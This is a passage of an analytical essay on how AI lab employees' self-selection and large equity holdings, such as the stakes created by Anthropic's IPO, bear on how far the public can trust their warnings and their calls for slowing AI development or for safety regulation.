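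Self-selection can also favor people who are worried about AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety, and the company has attracted people who want to make AI less dangerous. That may help explain why the share of employees who signed was five times as high there as at Google. If someone joined a lab because they already feared AI, their fear isn't necessarily based on what they saw there.

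Outsiders should therefore consider how an employee became worried. A warning from an engineer who joined as an enthusiast and changed their mind is stronger evidence than the same warning from someone who was already worried when they joined. It would help if labs let an independent body ask new employees how dangerous they think AI is, and ask them again each year, including after they leave. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a workforce has grown calmer because its members learned more or because the most worried ones left.

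### What employees own

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights that turn into shares. Employees usually receive these in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. An engineer with a grant worth $8 million over four years would gain $2 million for each year they stayed and would normally lose the rest by leaving. The grant gives them a reason to want the company's value to rise and to avoid doing anything that could get them fired.

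Anthropic's IPO made these stakes very large. Compton reports that the company's employees together held about $232 billion of equity, or almost $44 million each on average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires were each set to be worth $100 million or more, while *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) puts that group at 600. If Firoz is right, those 600 people held at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total, so a typical employee owned less than the average. Almost everyone at the company was still a millionaire on paper.

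OpenAI has let its staff sell shares to outside investors. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. That was nearly six times the valuation in the sale that Sam Altman's dismissal had put in doubt two years earlier.

These holdings give most employees a reason to want faster development. If a slowdown cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent and reduced everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, an employee with average holdings would lose more than $4 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so the employee's own reduction in risk would be worth about $140,000. Rich people would pay more than that for the same reduction, but even at ten times the price, a purely selfish employee would vote against the slowdown, since nearly all of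 its benefit would go to the other 8 billion people.

An employee who asks for a slower pace is probably acting against their financial interest, so greed is a poor explanation for the request, though the employee may still be wrong. An employee who reassures the public may be acting in line with that interest. Money can also bias people less obviously, since someone with $40 million at stake may sincerely come to believe that their company is the responsible one and that stopping would only help its rivals.

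Wealth can also make employees more independent. A person with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign tomorrow, or to strike for a year without a strike fund. The company has the most financial control over employees whose shares haven't vested, who tend to be newer and less senior.

Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. Such pledges reduce personal temptation but don't remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who wants to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research can give more if the share price rises.

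An American federal judge who owns even one share in a company involved in a case must withdraw, but a witness who owns thousands may still testify, provided that the court can find out about the shares and allow for them. By that standard, employees with equity are acceptable witnesses to the danger of AI but poor judges of how fast their own company should go. Executives are even less suited to judge, because their stakes are usually larger.

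### Do calls for safety protect the leading labs?

Staff could profit from caution in one way. If safety rules kept new competitors out, the leading companies would be worth more, and so would their employees' shares. The Next Web says that every safety letter from the big labs draws the charge that this is the motive, but that the charge is unproven. Regulatory capture by AI labs was also among the top concerns of the 350 experts whom the think tank CFR surveyed about AI's future.

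Whether the charge of self-interest is fair depends on the rule employees support. Suppose every developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a start-up that had raised $100 million would spend half of it in the first year. Employees of a large lab who campaigned for that rule would deserve suspicion. Laws can avoid much of the problem by exempting smaller companies, as New York's RAISE Act does.

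A limit on how capable any model may be would have nearly the opposite effect. The leaders would reach the limit first and have to wait while everyone else caught up, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the leaders' models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the share filing that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Employees who signed Pacing the Frontier had asked for the means to slow the use of AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it would still owe during a slowdown.

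The hardest case is an agreement under which all the leading labs slow down together. Each would keep its position relative to the others and might spend less, as members of a cartel can earn more by each producing less. One signer at OpenAI, Geoff Penington, acknowledged that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Such an agreement could improve both public safety and the labs' profits, so outsiders couldn't judge it by its proposers' motives. They would need to check whether new companies could still enter the market and whether someone independent had set the terms.

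Another version of the charge is that talk of AI's dangers is advertising, since a product that might end the world must be impressive. That may be true of some press releases. But Anthropic's filing was its best opportunity to use fear to sell shares, and Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. The company apparently did not expect fear to attract investors.

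Pacing the Frontier didn't specify which kind of slowdown the new tools would serve, so readers can't rule out from its text that the signers want to protect their employers. The signers could make that charge much harder to sustain by disclosing what they own and supporting rules that bind their own company at least as tightly as its smaller rivals. Those with vested shares could also sell them and invest the money in a fund that doesn't depend on AI.
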